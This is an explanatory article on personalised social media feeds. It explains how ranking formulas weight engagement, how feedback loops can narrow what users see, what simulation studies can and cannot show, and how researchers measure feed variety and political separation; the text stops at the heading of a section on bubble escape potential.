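# Personalised feeds on social media: how to measure filter bubbles, and what user-satisfaction studies can show

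## What a filter bubble is and how a feed chooses posts

Social media platforms hold far more posts than anyone could read, so software chooses a small number for each user and puts them in order. In a personalised feed, it does this by predicting how the user will respond. It is usually compared with a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A filter bubble is a narrowing of what a user sees, caused by personalisation. Critics fear that this leaves people ill-informed or hostile to those who disagree with them, while defenders point out that users often say they like what they get. The dispute has lasted well over a decade, partly because "filter bubble" covers several different claims.

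### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than social media. Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the phrase "Daily Me" in his 1995 book *Being Digital* for a virtual newspaper made to one reader's tastes. Students at the Lab had already built a working version called Fishwrap. The law professor Cass Sunstein took up the idea in *Republic.com* (2001), describing readers who did much of the filtering knowingly. He saw a political danger in this, because citizens who read only what they have picked in advance stop running into views and subjects they did not ask for.

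Internet activist Eli Pariser named the filter bubble in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*, which describes filtering that readers do not control. Its best-known example appears in *What the Ultra-Personalized Internet Is Hiding from You*, an edited excerpt published by GOOD. In the spring of 2010, while the Deepwater Horizon well was leaking oil into the Gulf of Mexico, Pariser asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news. One friend's first page of results had links about the spill, while the other's had only an advertisement by BP about it.

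This is thin evidence because it comes from a single pair of searches, and results can depend on a person's location as well as what she has clicked. Both friends were educated, left-leaning women in the American Northeast, so opposing politics are unlikely to explain the difference. A difference between two people's results also doesn't show that either set is narrow, since both could be varied, and two identical sets could both be narrow.

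Others tried the test themselves. In 2011, the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people of differing politics run the same searches and found only minor variation, with no ideological pattern. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that some casual experiments found different results and others did not. When an interviewer raised the failed attempts in The World's *What the internet is hiding from you* (2013), Pariser cited an academic paper that, by his account, found about 64 per cent of Google results differ after some 3,000 queries.

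Pariser's other anecdote fits social media better because it involves posts from people he had chosen to hear from. He liked to know what conservatives were thinking and had conservative friends on Facebook, but their links stopped appearing in his Top News feed. He concluded that Facebook had registered that he clicked his progressive friends' links more often.

### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes

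Filter bubbles and echo chambers are different, though many writers use the terms interchangeably. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly encounter views like their own, whatever the cause. A circle of friends can be one, and so can a chronological feed if the user follows only accounts that share her politics. A filter bubble is caused specifically by personalisation, and it need not involve opinions. If ranking has reduced someone's feed to football, that is a filter bubble even if the fans posting in it disagree with each other.

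A filter bubble can produce an echo chamber. If a user follows as many left-wing as right-wing accounts but her personalised feed shows her almost nothing from the right, the filter bubble has put her in an echo chamber. If she had followed only left-wing accounts, her feed might look much the same, but the ranking would have done little to cause this.

A "rabbit hole" is a series of recommendations that leads a user step by step towards more extreme or more specialised material. YouTube is the platform most often accused of creating them. To detect a rabbit hole, a researcher has to follow the same user through many recommendations, but could in principle detect a filter bubble by comparing a single day's feed with what that user might otherwise have seen. Either can occur without the other, since a feed can be varied every day and still drift a long way in a year, or be narrow from the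 first week and never drift.

### From inventory to feed

The first social media feeds were chronological. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* explains one advantage of this design, which is that users always knew why they were seeing a post. But chronological feeds worked badly once the volume of posts grew much faster than people's free time. The newest post was less likely to be the most interesting one, and people who wanted an audience had a strong incentive to post constantly.

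A sequence of filters replaced them. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the common design from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Platforms have since switched to newer models within this design, but the order of the steps has largely stayed the same.

A feed starts with an inventory of all the posts it could show a user at a given moment. For the part of Facebook's feed that comes from a user's connections, Meta defines the inventory as new or newly active posts from friends, followed Pages and joined Groups, excluding posts flagged for breaking the rules. Facebook then adds recommended posts, which come from a portion of the platform's public content, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. X likewise mixes posts from followed accounts with posts that a retrieval model finds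 elsewhere. A user's choices of whom to follow therefore shape part of the inventory before ranking begins, but both platforms can also add posts from well beyond those choices.

A quick selection step that takes little computation then cuts the inventory down to candidates. Thorburn and colleagues put the usual number at about 500. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's 2023 system gathered roughly 1,500, about half from followed accounts. Simple filters also remove posts at this stage. On X, they remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Posts removed here never receive a score, so a study that examines only the ranking of candidates can miss narrowing that happened earlier.

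Next, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to perform each of many actions on each candidate post. These actions are called engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent watching. Meta says Facebook's feed uses more than 100 prediction models, which draw on thousands of signals, including how long the user looks at photos and how often she interacts with each friend. A few of the models predict survey answers, such as whether she would call a post "worth your time". The models learn from past engagement. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses a borrowed description of what they work out: how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this post. Age, location and social connections help to establish similarity, but past behaviour counts most.

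### How the score works

The platform now has a list of probabilities for every candidate and needs a single order. The standard solution is a weighted sum. If *p* is the predicted probability of an action and *w* is the weight the platform gives that action, then

score = *w*(like) × *p*(like) + *w*(reply) × *p*(reply) + …

with one term for each kind of engagement. Suppose there are only two kinds, and that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. Post A has a 10% chance of getting a like from this user and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 3% chance of each.

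| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 10 | Score if a reply counts 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 |
| Post B | 3% | 3% | 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.33 | 0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12 |

Post B ranks first, although out of a thousand similar users, about 100 would like post A and only 30 would like post B. If the weight of a reply were cut to 3.5, the posts would tie, and at 3, post A would rank first. The users and their habits are the same in both columns. The models predict what people will do, but the platform decides how much each action is worth. The claim that "the algorithm gives people what they want" leaves out that decision.

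The invented weights are close to real ones. In the code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes. Li and Gao note that the weights X published in August 2026 reduced the reply to 5. A like still counts 0.5, so a reply is now worth ten likes, as in the example. Other actions now count for more, such as copying a post's link to share it, which earns about 20 points according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026).

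The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed that platforms adjust their weights frequently, and that Twitter had already revised its file once since releasing it. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of successive code releases, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 by December 2026, and says the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had grown from 43.2 points in August to 55.72. A study therefore describes a feed only during certain months, and a result from 2020 or 2023 may reflect a formula that no longer exists.

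JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of X's August 2026 code, explains that the weight for reports multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report a post, not the number of reports the post has received. People who misread the weight of −234 concluded that one report must cancel 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting a post and a 10% chance of liking it, the report term subtracts about 0.02 and the like term adds 0.05. Because the score depends on both the post and the viewer, two people who follow the same accounts can end up with different feeds.

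Because the terms are added together, one kind of engagement can also make up for the absence of another. In the example, a post with no chance of a reply scores the same as B if its chance of a like is 33%. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility" and argue that it favours unreliable sources, whose posts draw more quick reactions and fewer replies. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking and ran it on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it, while holding back posts with few predicted replies or quotes reduced it substantially. This was a simulation, so the result depends on their model of how users behave, but it suggests that the form of the formula can matter as much as its weights.

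### Rules on quality and variety

No large platform ranks posts on engagement alone. The score usually includes terms that push a post down if it looks like clickbait, low-quality news or the work of a fake account. The sample formula that Brown takes from Thorburn and colleagues adds 10 times the probability that a post will be shared and subtracts 10 times the probability that it is clickbait, so a post that is certain to be clickbait would have to be certain to be shared for those two terms to cancel out.

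The system scores each post separately, so a feed ranked by score alone can lack variety. If one political story is causing outrage, twenty posts about it may all score highly and fill the top of the feed. A final re-ranking step breaks up such runs. Instagram's Explore page has penalised successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with limiting the number of very similar videos in a stretch. Platforms also have a commercial reason to keep feeds varied. *Recommender Systems 101* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) notes that less variety may be more engaging in the short term but spoil the experience over a longer period.

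JOPR reports how much X's rules reduce a post's score, as of August 2026. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third keeps 43.75%, and no later post keeps less than 25%. In the example, if post B is its author's second, its score drops from 0.33 to 0.206 and it still just beats A. If it is the third, its score drops to 0.14 and A goes first. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose a quarter of their score, and a last step penalises posts that are too similar to others already selected.

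Platforms build in rules that work against sameness, so the common picture of a feed that only serves more of the same is incomplete. But a rule against repeating authors doesn't guarantee any other kind of variety, because it doesn't lower the scores of ten posts by ten different people who all hold the same opinion. The effect of a similarity rule depends on what the system counts as similar. It may score two articles that make opposite arguments about one election as more alike than two articles from the same political side, one about tax and the other about immigration.

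### Four claims in one

People who say that a feed puts users in a filter bubble usually mean that users see a narrow range of posts, that the algorithm caused this, that it changes the users, and that the change is harmful. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false, and evidence for one is rarely enough to establish another.

To find out whether people see a narrow range of posts, researchers need to measure exposure, meaning the posts a user was shown, as distinct from those that were available or clicked. They need a record of the posts on the screen, a measure of variety and a standard of comparison, since nine topics in a week is neither many nor few in itself. Click records can't replace a record of what was shown, because a person can scroll past forty varied posts and open two similar ones.

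To attribute a lopsided feed to personalisation, a researcher also has to estimate what the same person would have seen without it. Suppose 80% of the political posts in a user's inventory come from her own side, and 82% of those in her feed do. Her feed is lopsided, but ranking has added only two percentage points. Pariser's story about Facebook is at least the right kind of evidence, because he knew that he had conservative friends and that their links were missing from his feed. But he had no count of their posts or of everyone else's.

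A feed's effect on people has to be measured by what they know, what they believe and how they feel about the other side. Pariser noticed that his feed had tilted away from conservatives, but he still wanted to hear from them, so his exposure had changed while his attitude apparently had not. Larger studies have found a similar gap between exposure and attitudes. Li and Gao's survey of the literature includes work on Facebook around the 2020 US election that found marked ideological segregation in the news people saw, and an experiment from the same period in which reducing like-minded posts did not measurably change attitudes.

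Judging whether a filter bubble is harmful requires a standard of harm as well as a measurement of exposure. A user whose feed fills up with gardening posts may learn a lot about soil but lose track of the city council, and people will disagree about whether she is worse off. Her satisfaction is some evidence of whether the feed is good for her, but very little evidence of whether her exposure is narrow, since she cannot see the posts that the feed left out.

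### Reading experimental results

The most direct way to learn how a feed affects people is a randomised experiment, which assigns people at random to different versions of the feed. The groups are then alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the cause.

Researchers often report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD) to compare studies that use different scales. One SD is the typical spread of an outcome across people. If people's warmth towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, has an SD of 20 points, a feed that raises warmth by 2 points has an effect of 0.10 SD.

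Every such estimate is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, and if the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. With 1,000 people in each group, an estimate of 0.10 SD has an interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19. With 50 in each group, the interval is roughly −0.29 to 0.49, which is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction or no effect.

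## How ranking by past behaviour can narrow a feed

The models behind a personalised feed are trained on users' reactions to posts the feed has already shown them. This creates a feedback loop in which the user reacts to a few posts, the platform updates its models, and the next feed shifts towards whatever drew a reaction. A slight preference can therefore lead to a lopsided feed, even if the preference never gets stronger.

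### A two-topic example

Suppose a feed starts with 500 posts about football and 500 about cooking, and a user always clicks on 12% of the football posts and 10% of the cooking posts. The platform sets each topic's share of the next feed in proportion to the clicks it received. Football gets 60 clicks and cooking gets 50, so football's share rises to 60/110, or 54.5%. In the second feed, football has more posts as well as a higher click rate, so its share of the third feed rises to 59%.

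The pattern is easier to follow in odds, meaning the ratio of football posts to cooking posts. Each round multiplies the odds by 12/10, or 1.2, so after *n* rounds

football's share = 1.2ⁿ / (1 + 1.2ⁿ)

| Rounds completed | Football's share | Football's share if a fifth of slots are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 67% |
| 10 | 86% | 79% |
| 20 | 97% | 88% |

After twenty rounds the user would still click on 10% of cooking posts, but she hardly sees any. The platform has treated total clicks as a measure of her interest, even though the totals also depend on how many posts of each kind it showed her. Dividing clicks by posts shown would give 12% for football and 10% for cooking every time. That correction doesn't guarantee variety, though, because even with the exact rates, a system that always showed the topic with the higher one would fill the feed with football immediately.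 Real feeds are less extreme because they score individual posts, so an excellent recipe can rank above a dull match report.

In the last column, the platform fills a fifth of the slots at random between the two topics. Half of those slots go to cooking, so football can never pass 90%. The column assumes that the platform reweights only the slots it did not fill at random. If it reweights the whole feed, football's share settles at about 66%. Users would not notice this difference in method, but it can raise cooking's share from as little as a tenth of the feed to about a third.

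### When clicking changes the user

The user in this example has fixed tastes. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues modelled a user whose tastes change with what she sees. In the simplest version of their model, her interest in an item rises a little when she clicks on it and falls a little when she sees it and doesn't click. Greater interest makes the next click more likely. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, her interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it began, towards either obsession or aversion.

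They also simulated a system that showed five items at a time. Four of the five algorithms they tried quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure; the fifth chose items at random. Algorithms that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed faster than those that had to learn them by trial and error. Random exploration usually slowed the narrowing, but sometimes sped it up by helping the system discover the most habit-forming items.

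A steady supply of new items can prevent this, because the system then doesn't have to keep showing any one item indefinitely. Social media has plenty of new posts, but they help less if the user is interested in a topic, such as football, because there is always another post about it. Whether clicking strengthens interest at all matters more. It may for someone discovering a new hobby, but someone who has just read three recipes may not want another.

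### Similar users and suggested accounts

A feed can also narrow because of what other people do. Many systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends things that similar users liked. If two people both watch football and one also watches running videos, the system may start showing running videos to the other. This broadens that person's feed, but it also makes the two feeds more alike.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes to measure this effect. They calculated the overlap between two users by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two people who each watched ten videos, five of them the same, would score 5/15, or 0.33. Because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, they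 compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes.

With systems trained only once, users became slightly too alike, then drifted back to the ideal level of similarity. When systems were retrained every round on behaviour that their own recommendations had influenced, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than their tastes warranted, without giving them more value from the items. Users who got the least value generally had the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour, which suggests that the harm fell mainly on people with unusual tastes.

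Homogenisation of this kind is different from a filter bubble. If everyone watches the same fifty videos on fifty subjects, each person's viewing is varied but identical to everyone else's. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) measured the two effects separately in a simulation and found that recommendations based on past consumption made users more alike while barely changing the variety of what each one consumed.

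Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people and simulated two further years of shopping, retraining the recommender every month. As simulated shoppers relied more on recommendations, each one's purchases became more evenly spread across product categories, while for most algorithms total purchases became more concentrated on a few popular ones. Whether shoppers became more alike depended on the algorithm, with one raising the average overlap between them by as much as 110% and another lowering it by up to 33%. The gain in individual variety may be partly due to the comparison. Shoppers choosing for themselves drew 40% of their options from things they already bought often, so even a recommender that suggested only slightly more varied products could improve on that.

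Suggested accounts work more slowly, by adding to the posts available for all of a user's later feeds, including her chronological one. If a platform suggests accounts that her friends follow, and most of her friends share her politics, most of the suggested accounts probably will too. Each one she accepts then makes the next batch more one-sided. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (2021) reports simulations in which suggestions strengthened echo chambers only if links between like-minded people already outnumbered other links. In networks that had already split into separate camps, the effect was negligible or reversed.

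Evidence from real platforms is clearer about popularity than about politics. When Twitter introduced its "Who to Follow" suggestions in 2010, accounts of all sizes gained followers, but those that were already popular gained the most, according to *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024). Recommendations can also have lasting effects. In an experiment on X, described later, people kept following accounts they had found through its personalised feed.

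### What pushes the other way

A platform that shows a user only what she already likes can't find out what else she might like. Recommender systems therefore do some exploration, which means showing posts whose appeal to her is uncertain to learn from her reaction. The opposite is exploitation, which means showing posts that are already predicted to succeed. The random slots in the football example are a crude form of exploration.

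TikTok seems to explore a good deal, at least with new users. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) estimates that 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos recommended to real users exploited their known interests. Some of the others may have been bad guesses rather than deliberate exploration. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which repeated earlier tests and found that many of their results did not reproduce well, puts the share near the low end of that range. Accounts that liked videos got a wide mix of topics at first, then a much more concentrated feed after about 1,000 videos. If this pattern is general, a study that follows new accounts for a few days will miss most of the narrowing.

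Variety rules can also limit the loop. A rule that capped any topic at 70% of the feed would hold football to that share, but a penalty for repeated authors would not.

The loop follows reactions, and people react to posts that annoy them, so it can also lead towards things the user dislikes or disagrees with. This may be part of the reason one study of X, discussed in a later section, found that the platform's algorithm promotes posts at odds with users' values. A feed can become narrower in tone, with more and more arguments, even as its share of cross-cutting content rises.

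The loop can also reverse if the user's behaviour changes. In the football example, if her click rates swapped after round 20, the feed would need another 20 rounds to return to an even split. Real systems may adapt faster. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) describes a YouTube study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues that used automated accounts to imitate real viewers. When accounts with a strongly political history switched to moderate videos, their recommendations shifted too after roughly 30 videos.

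### Boredom, and the evidence from Kuaishou

Boredom could stop the loop even if the platform does nothing. Suppose the user's click rate on football drops by one percentage point for every ten points that football's share of the feed rises above 50%. At a 70% share, she clicks on 10% of football posts, the same as for cooking, so the odds stop growing and the feed settles at 70% football.

In *CIRS*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for this effect on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They used the viewing records of 7,176 users from 5 to 11 August 2020, covering 34.2 million views of 3.1 million videos. Each video had one to four of 31 category tags. The researchers inferred satisfaction, which they had not asked users about, from the fraction of a video that a user watched and the time spent in its comments section. They grouped the views by how many videos with the same tag the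 user had watched within an hour, and separately by the time since the last one.

Both signs of satisfaction fell as videos with the same tag became more frequent and as the gap between them got shorter. The researchers concluded that overexposure hurts satisfaction. They noted that even their smallest group contained 31,277 views, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But a large sample can't show whether seeing more videos with the same tag causes shorter viewing or results from it. Someone who watches 50 videos with one tag in an hour can spend an average of at most 72 seconds on each, including time in the comments, so short viewing is partly a result of the high count itself. A user who is tired or restless for some other reason will also swipe faster and so see more videos of every kind. The records average about 680 views per person per day, which suggests that many were quick swipes.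 Boredom would produce this pattern, but to measure boredom, the platform would have to vary the repetition at random and compare people whose viewing was otherwise similar.

Gao and colleagues went on to build a recommender that avoids repetition. It estimates satisfaction as

satisfaction = interest / (1 + overexposure)

where overexposure is higher if the user has recently seen many similar videos. An overexposure of 1 halves the satisfaction she gets from a video, even though her underlying interest is the same. Their recommender did better than the alternatives in simulated sessions, but they had programmed the simulated users to get bored and leave, so a system designed to avoid boring them had a natural advantage.

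### What simulations can show

Outside researchers can't rerun a real platform for a year under different rules, so most work on long-term feedback loops relies on simulation. A simulation has to assume how people behave, and those assumptions often largely determine the result.

*SimTok* (Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to simulate 20 users. It gave each user a profile that included an age, a phone price and some initial interests, then recommended five short videos to each per round. The models received titles, tags and categories rather than the videos themselves. Variety dropped sharply in the first few rounds. It partly recovered among users whose profiles gave them a motive such as entertainment or escapism, but stayed low among those with a personality profile instead. Satisfaction, measured as the share of videos that got a positive response, broadly rose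 and fell with variety.

The study also reports the proportion of users "in" a filter bubble, counting a user as in one if she saw fewer categories than the median user. By that definition, no more than half of users can be in a bubble, however narrow all the feeds become. If every user saw twice as many categories, the proportion would stay the same. The proportion therefore doesn't measure how common filter bubbles are, even among the simulated users.

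The results also changed with the weights the researchers gave to different reactions. When comments and saves counted for more than passive watching, and skips counted against a video, variety rose and satisfaction stayed high. When passive watching counted most, satisfaction was at its highest and variety at its lowest. So the link between satisfaction and variety in the main experiment did not hold when the scoring changed, and it can't be treated as a general fact even about these 20 artificial users.

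In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, Koley and Digrajkar (2025) used simpler simulated users, which followed explicit rules, so that the feed and the follow network could change together. They ran 100 users for 50 steps and switched recommendations on at either step 10 or step 40. The later start reduced clustering, the tendency for two people with a shared connection to be connected themselves, from 0.27 to 0.24, and increased the variety of content by 9%. They attribute this to users first forming links on their own, which creates connections between groups that last after recommendations begin.

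That may be right, but much of the result is built into the model's assumptions. When a user discovers someone they have not interacted with before, the chance that they follow that person is about 27% if the two have no interests in common and 73% if their interests are identical. When the researchers switched off this preference for similar people, clustering fell almost to its level without recommendations. The late starters also had only ten steps of recommendations, against forty for the early ones, so the comparison mixes the timing of recommendations with the amount (the researchers attribute 15% of the effect to the difference in amount). The effect shrank from 10% with 100 users to 6% with 5,000. With 10,000 users it was 5% and no longer statistically significant, although the researchers ran that version only three times. The model reproduced several overall statistics of the social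 network Bluesky to within about 6%, but different rules of behaviour can produce the same overall statistics, so a good match is only weak evidence that the model's rules are right.

Assumptions about satisfaction matter just as much. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) models users whose opinions move towards the content they see, and who are most satisfied when content matches their opinions exactly. In this model, a recommender that maximises satisfaction will produce clusters of opinion. These users never tire of repetition, whereas users in Gao and colleagues' simulation eventually leave because of it. A platform would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two models about whether showing more of the same is good for satisfaction, because their designers made different assumptions.

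The choice of measure can reverse a finding. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, spent months trying to reproduce the results of Chaney and colleagues, who had compared each user with the person the algorithm rated most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true tastes instead, which changed one line among hundreds in the code. With the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than the ideal recommender did, but with pairing by true tastes, two of the main methods made them less alike. Both are reasonable ways to measure homogenisation. Winecoff and colleagues also compared four simulations of filter bubbles. In two, the algorithm caused the bubbles, and in the other two, users' own preferences did. They concluded that the simulations differ in too many ways for anyone to work out why their results disagree.

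A sensible check on a simulation is to change its arbitrary choices one at a time and see whether the result holds. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out such a test for 100 users simulated by language models, who discuss AI regulation. The test keeps their opinions fixed and varies settings such as how many posts they see and how much they remember. If an echo chamber appears or disappears when the length of the memory changes, it is probably due more to the software than to how people behave.

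Simulations are still useful for showing that a mechanism can work. Winecoff and colleagues cite the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which simulated residents have a single preference about who their neighbours are. That preference is enough to divide the whole neighbourhood, although the model barely resembles a real city. The model showed that segregation can arise this way, but measuring how much of Chicago's segregation did would require data from Chicago. The football example likewise shows that a gap of two percentage points in click rates can produce a feed that is 97% football, but not that any platform reweights topics like this, or that many users have preferences steady enough for it to matter.

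## Measuring how varied a feed is

A feed can be varied in one respect and narrow in another, so a researcher first has to decide what kind of variety to measure, over what period, whether to study one user or many, and what to compare the result with. These decisions can change the result more than the choice of formula does.

### Variety of what, and for whom

Posts differ in topic, source, viewpoint and tone. Someone worried about hostility between political parties will mostly want to measure viewpoint and tone, while someone worried that people are losing track of local news will want to measure topic and source.

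In each case, the result depends on how the posts are labelled. If a feed that used to cover ten sports now covers only football, a scheme with a single "sport" category will show no change. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of short videos in which filter bubbles looked stronger as the categories became more detailed. Labelling errors tend to make a one-sided feed look more balanced than it is. If software assigns 10% of political posts to the wrong party, a feed drawn entirely from one party will appear to be 10% from the other.

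How varied a feed appears depends on the period measured. A feed that covers a different topic each day has one topic when measured daily and seven when measured weekly. The number of posts also matters. Someone who reads 20 posts a week may seem to have a narrower feed than someone who reads 500, even if the platform draws both feeds from the same mix, because 20 posts can't cover more than 20 topics. Comparing equal numbers of posts avoids this problem.

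Variety across users is a separate matter from variety within one user's feed. *Recommender Systems* (2012), a review of the field, measures how far two users' lists differ as

difference = 1 − (posts in both lists / length of each list)

so two users whose 20-post feeds have 5 posts in common score 0.75. Another measure, coverage, is the share of all eligible posts that reach at least one user. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) warns that random recommendations can score very high on it. So could a platform that showed each user a single subject, provided that different users got different subjects.

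### Choosing a baseline

Suppose that 60% of the posts in a user's feed are about politics. Whether that is a lot depends on the comparison.

| Baseline | Politics in the baseline | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Her inventory | 55% | How much selection and ranking changed the mix |
| Her chronological feed | 45% | What difference switching feeds would make |
| Her own feed a year ago | 30% | How her feed has changed, for any reason, including an election |
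| Other users' feeds | 20% | How unusual her feed is |
| An even split across ten topics | 10% | How far her feed is from the maximum possible variety |

A critic could report that a user's feed contains six times as much politics as a balanced one, and the platform could reply that ranking added five percentage points. Both could be right, because they use different baselines. Only the comparisons with the user's inventory and her chronological feed come close to isolating what the platform did, and neither baseline is neutral. Her inventory depends on whom she follows, which earlier recommendations may have influenced. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often.

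In the EU, the largest platforms must offer users a feed that is not based on profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). This gives researchers a real feed to compare with the personalised one, although the law does not require the non-profiled feed to be chronological.

A researcher can also compare a feed with an ideal. *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* (Slokom, 2024) distinguishes descriptive measures, which record how varied a list is, from normative ones, which compare it with a goal suited to the subject. RADio, a normative framework, measures how far a list is from its goal, taking the order of the posts into account. But someone still has to choose the goal. If three parties won 60%, 30% and 10% of the vote, a feed that gave each a third of its political posts would meet a goal of equal time but fall far short of proportional representation.

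### Two feeds compared

A user who supports one political party could be shown either of two feeds of 20 posts. The first has 10 posts about politics, all from that party, 5 about sport and 5 about music. The second has 16 posts about politics, split evenly between two parties, 2 about sport and 2 about music.

| Measure | First feed | Second feed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 3 | 3 |
| Share of the largest topic | 50% | 80% |
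| Entropy across topics | 1.5 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Effective number of topics | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Average distance between posts, by topic | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Effective number of parties in political posts | 1 | 2 |
| Cross-cutting share of political posts | 0% | 50% |

Shannon entropy measures how evenly posts are spread across categories. If *p* is a category's share of the feed, then

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

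where Σ means adding up the results for every category. Entropy is zero if all the posts belong to one category and highest if every category has the same share. For the first feed, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

Most people find entropy in bits hard to interpret, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of categories, which is the number of equally common categories that would produce the same entropy. It equals 2 raised to the power of the entropy. The second feed has three topics, but it is about as varied as a feed split evenly between two.

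The second feed is therefore narrower in topic and broader in viewpoint. Combining topic and viewpoint into one score doesn't settle which feed is more varied, because the ranking depends on how posts are categorised. If each party's posts count as a separate category, the first feed stays at 1.5 bits while the second rises to 1.72 bits, or 3.3 effective categories, which reverses the ranking.

Entropy also treats all categories as equally different, so football is as far from tennis as it is from immigration. Average distance, which researchers often call intra-list diversity, allows for degrees of difference:

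average distance = sum of the distances between all pairs of posts / number of pairs

Twenty posts make 190 pairs. If posts on different topics are 1 apart and posts on the same topic are 0 apart, the first feed scores 125/190, or 0.66, and the second scores 68/190, or 0.36. The second feed also has 64 pairs of political posts from opposing parties. If the posts in each of these pairs are 0.5 apart, the second feed's score rises to 0.53, which is still lower than the first's. If they are more than about 0.89 apart, the second feed scores higher. Which feed counts as more varied therefore depends on a judgement about whether two parties' posts about politics differ almost as much as posts about politics and sport do.

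*A new system-wide diversity measure for recommendations with efficient algorithms* (2018) notes that average distance does not explicitly penalise a list for over-representing a category. Average distance can also favour extremes. On a left–right scale from 0 to 1, ten posts at each end have an average distance of 0.53, while twenty posts spaced evenly along the scale average 0.37. The standard version also ignores order. If the first feed's political posts all come at the top, someone who stops after ten posts sees a single topic, but the feed still scores 0.66.

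### Measuring political separation

The simplest measure of political variety is

cross-cutting share = political posts from the other side / all political posts

The second feed scores 50% for a supporter of either party. The first scores 0% for this user but would score 100% for someone from the opposing party, who would see nothing from her own side. A feed with a very high cross-cutting share can therefore be as one-sided as a feed with a very low one. The denominator also needs checking, since the second feed's share falls to 40% if posts about sport and music are counted. The measure ignores volume, so a feed with one political post can score 100%, and it counts an insult from the other side the same as an argument.

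An isolation index measures how far groups of users are separated from each other. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used one to study news audiences in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2011). A version for feeds is

isolation index = conservative share of what conservatives see − conservative share of what liberals see

An index of 0 means both groups see the same mix, and 1 means they see entirely different content. If conservative posts make up 70% of the political posts conservatives see and 30% of those liberals see, the index is 0.40. It would also be 0.40 if the shares were 95% and 55%, although both groups would then see mostly conservative posts.

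Because the index is an average, it can be low even when a small group is in a severe echo chamber. Suppose that nine in ten people on each side see an even mix and the rest see only their own side. The index would be 0.10, the same as if everyone's feed leaned 55–45 towards their own side. To tell these cases apart, a researcher also has to look at the distribution across users.

### Match to past interests

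A feed can also be narrow in the sense that it never departs from what the user already likes. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, separate novelty, which is how far a recommendation departs from past consumption, from diversity, which is how much the items in a list differ from each other. One way to measure the match between a feed and a user's history is to take the smaller of each topic's two shares and add them up:

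match = Σ min(share of history, share of feed)

For someone whose past clicks were 80% politics, 10% sport and 10% music, the second feed matches completely and the first scores 70%. For someone whose clicks were 50% politics, 25% sport and 25% music, the scores are reversed. A perfectly matched feed can therefore be narrow or fairly varied, depending on the person's past clicks.

The user's history also depends partly on what earlier feeds showed her. By round 20 of the football and cooking example, the feed would match her recent clicks almost perfectly, but that match would be weak evidence that the feed reflected her interests.

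### Bubble escape potential

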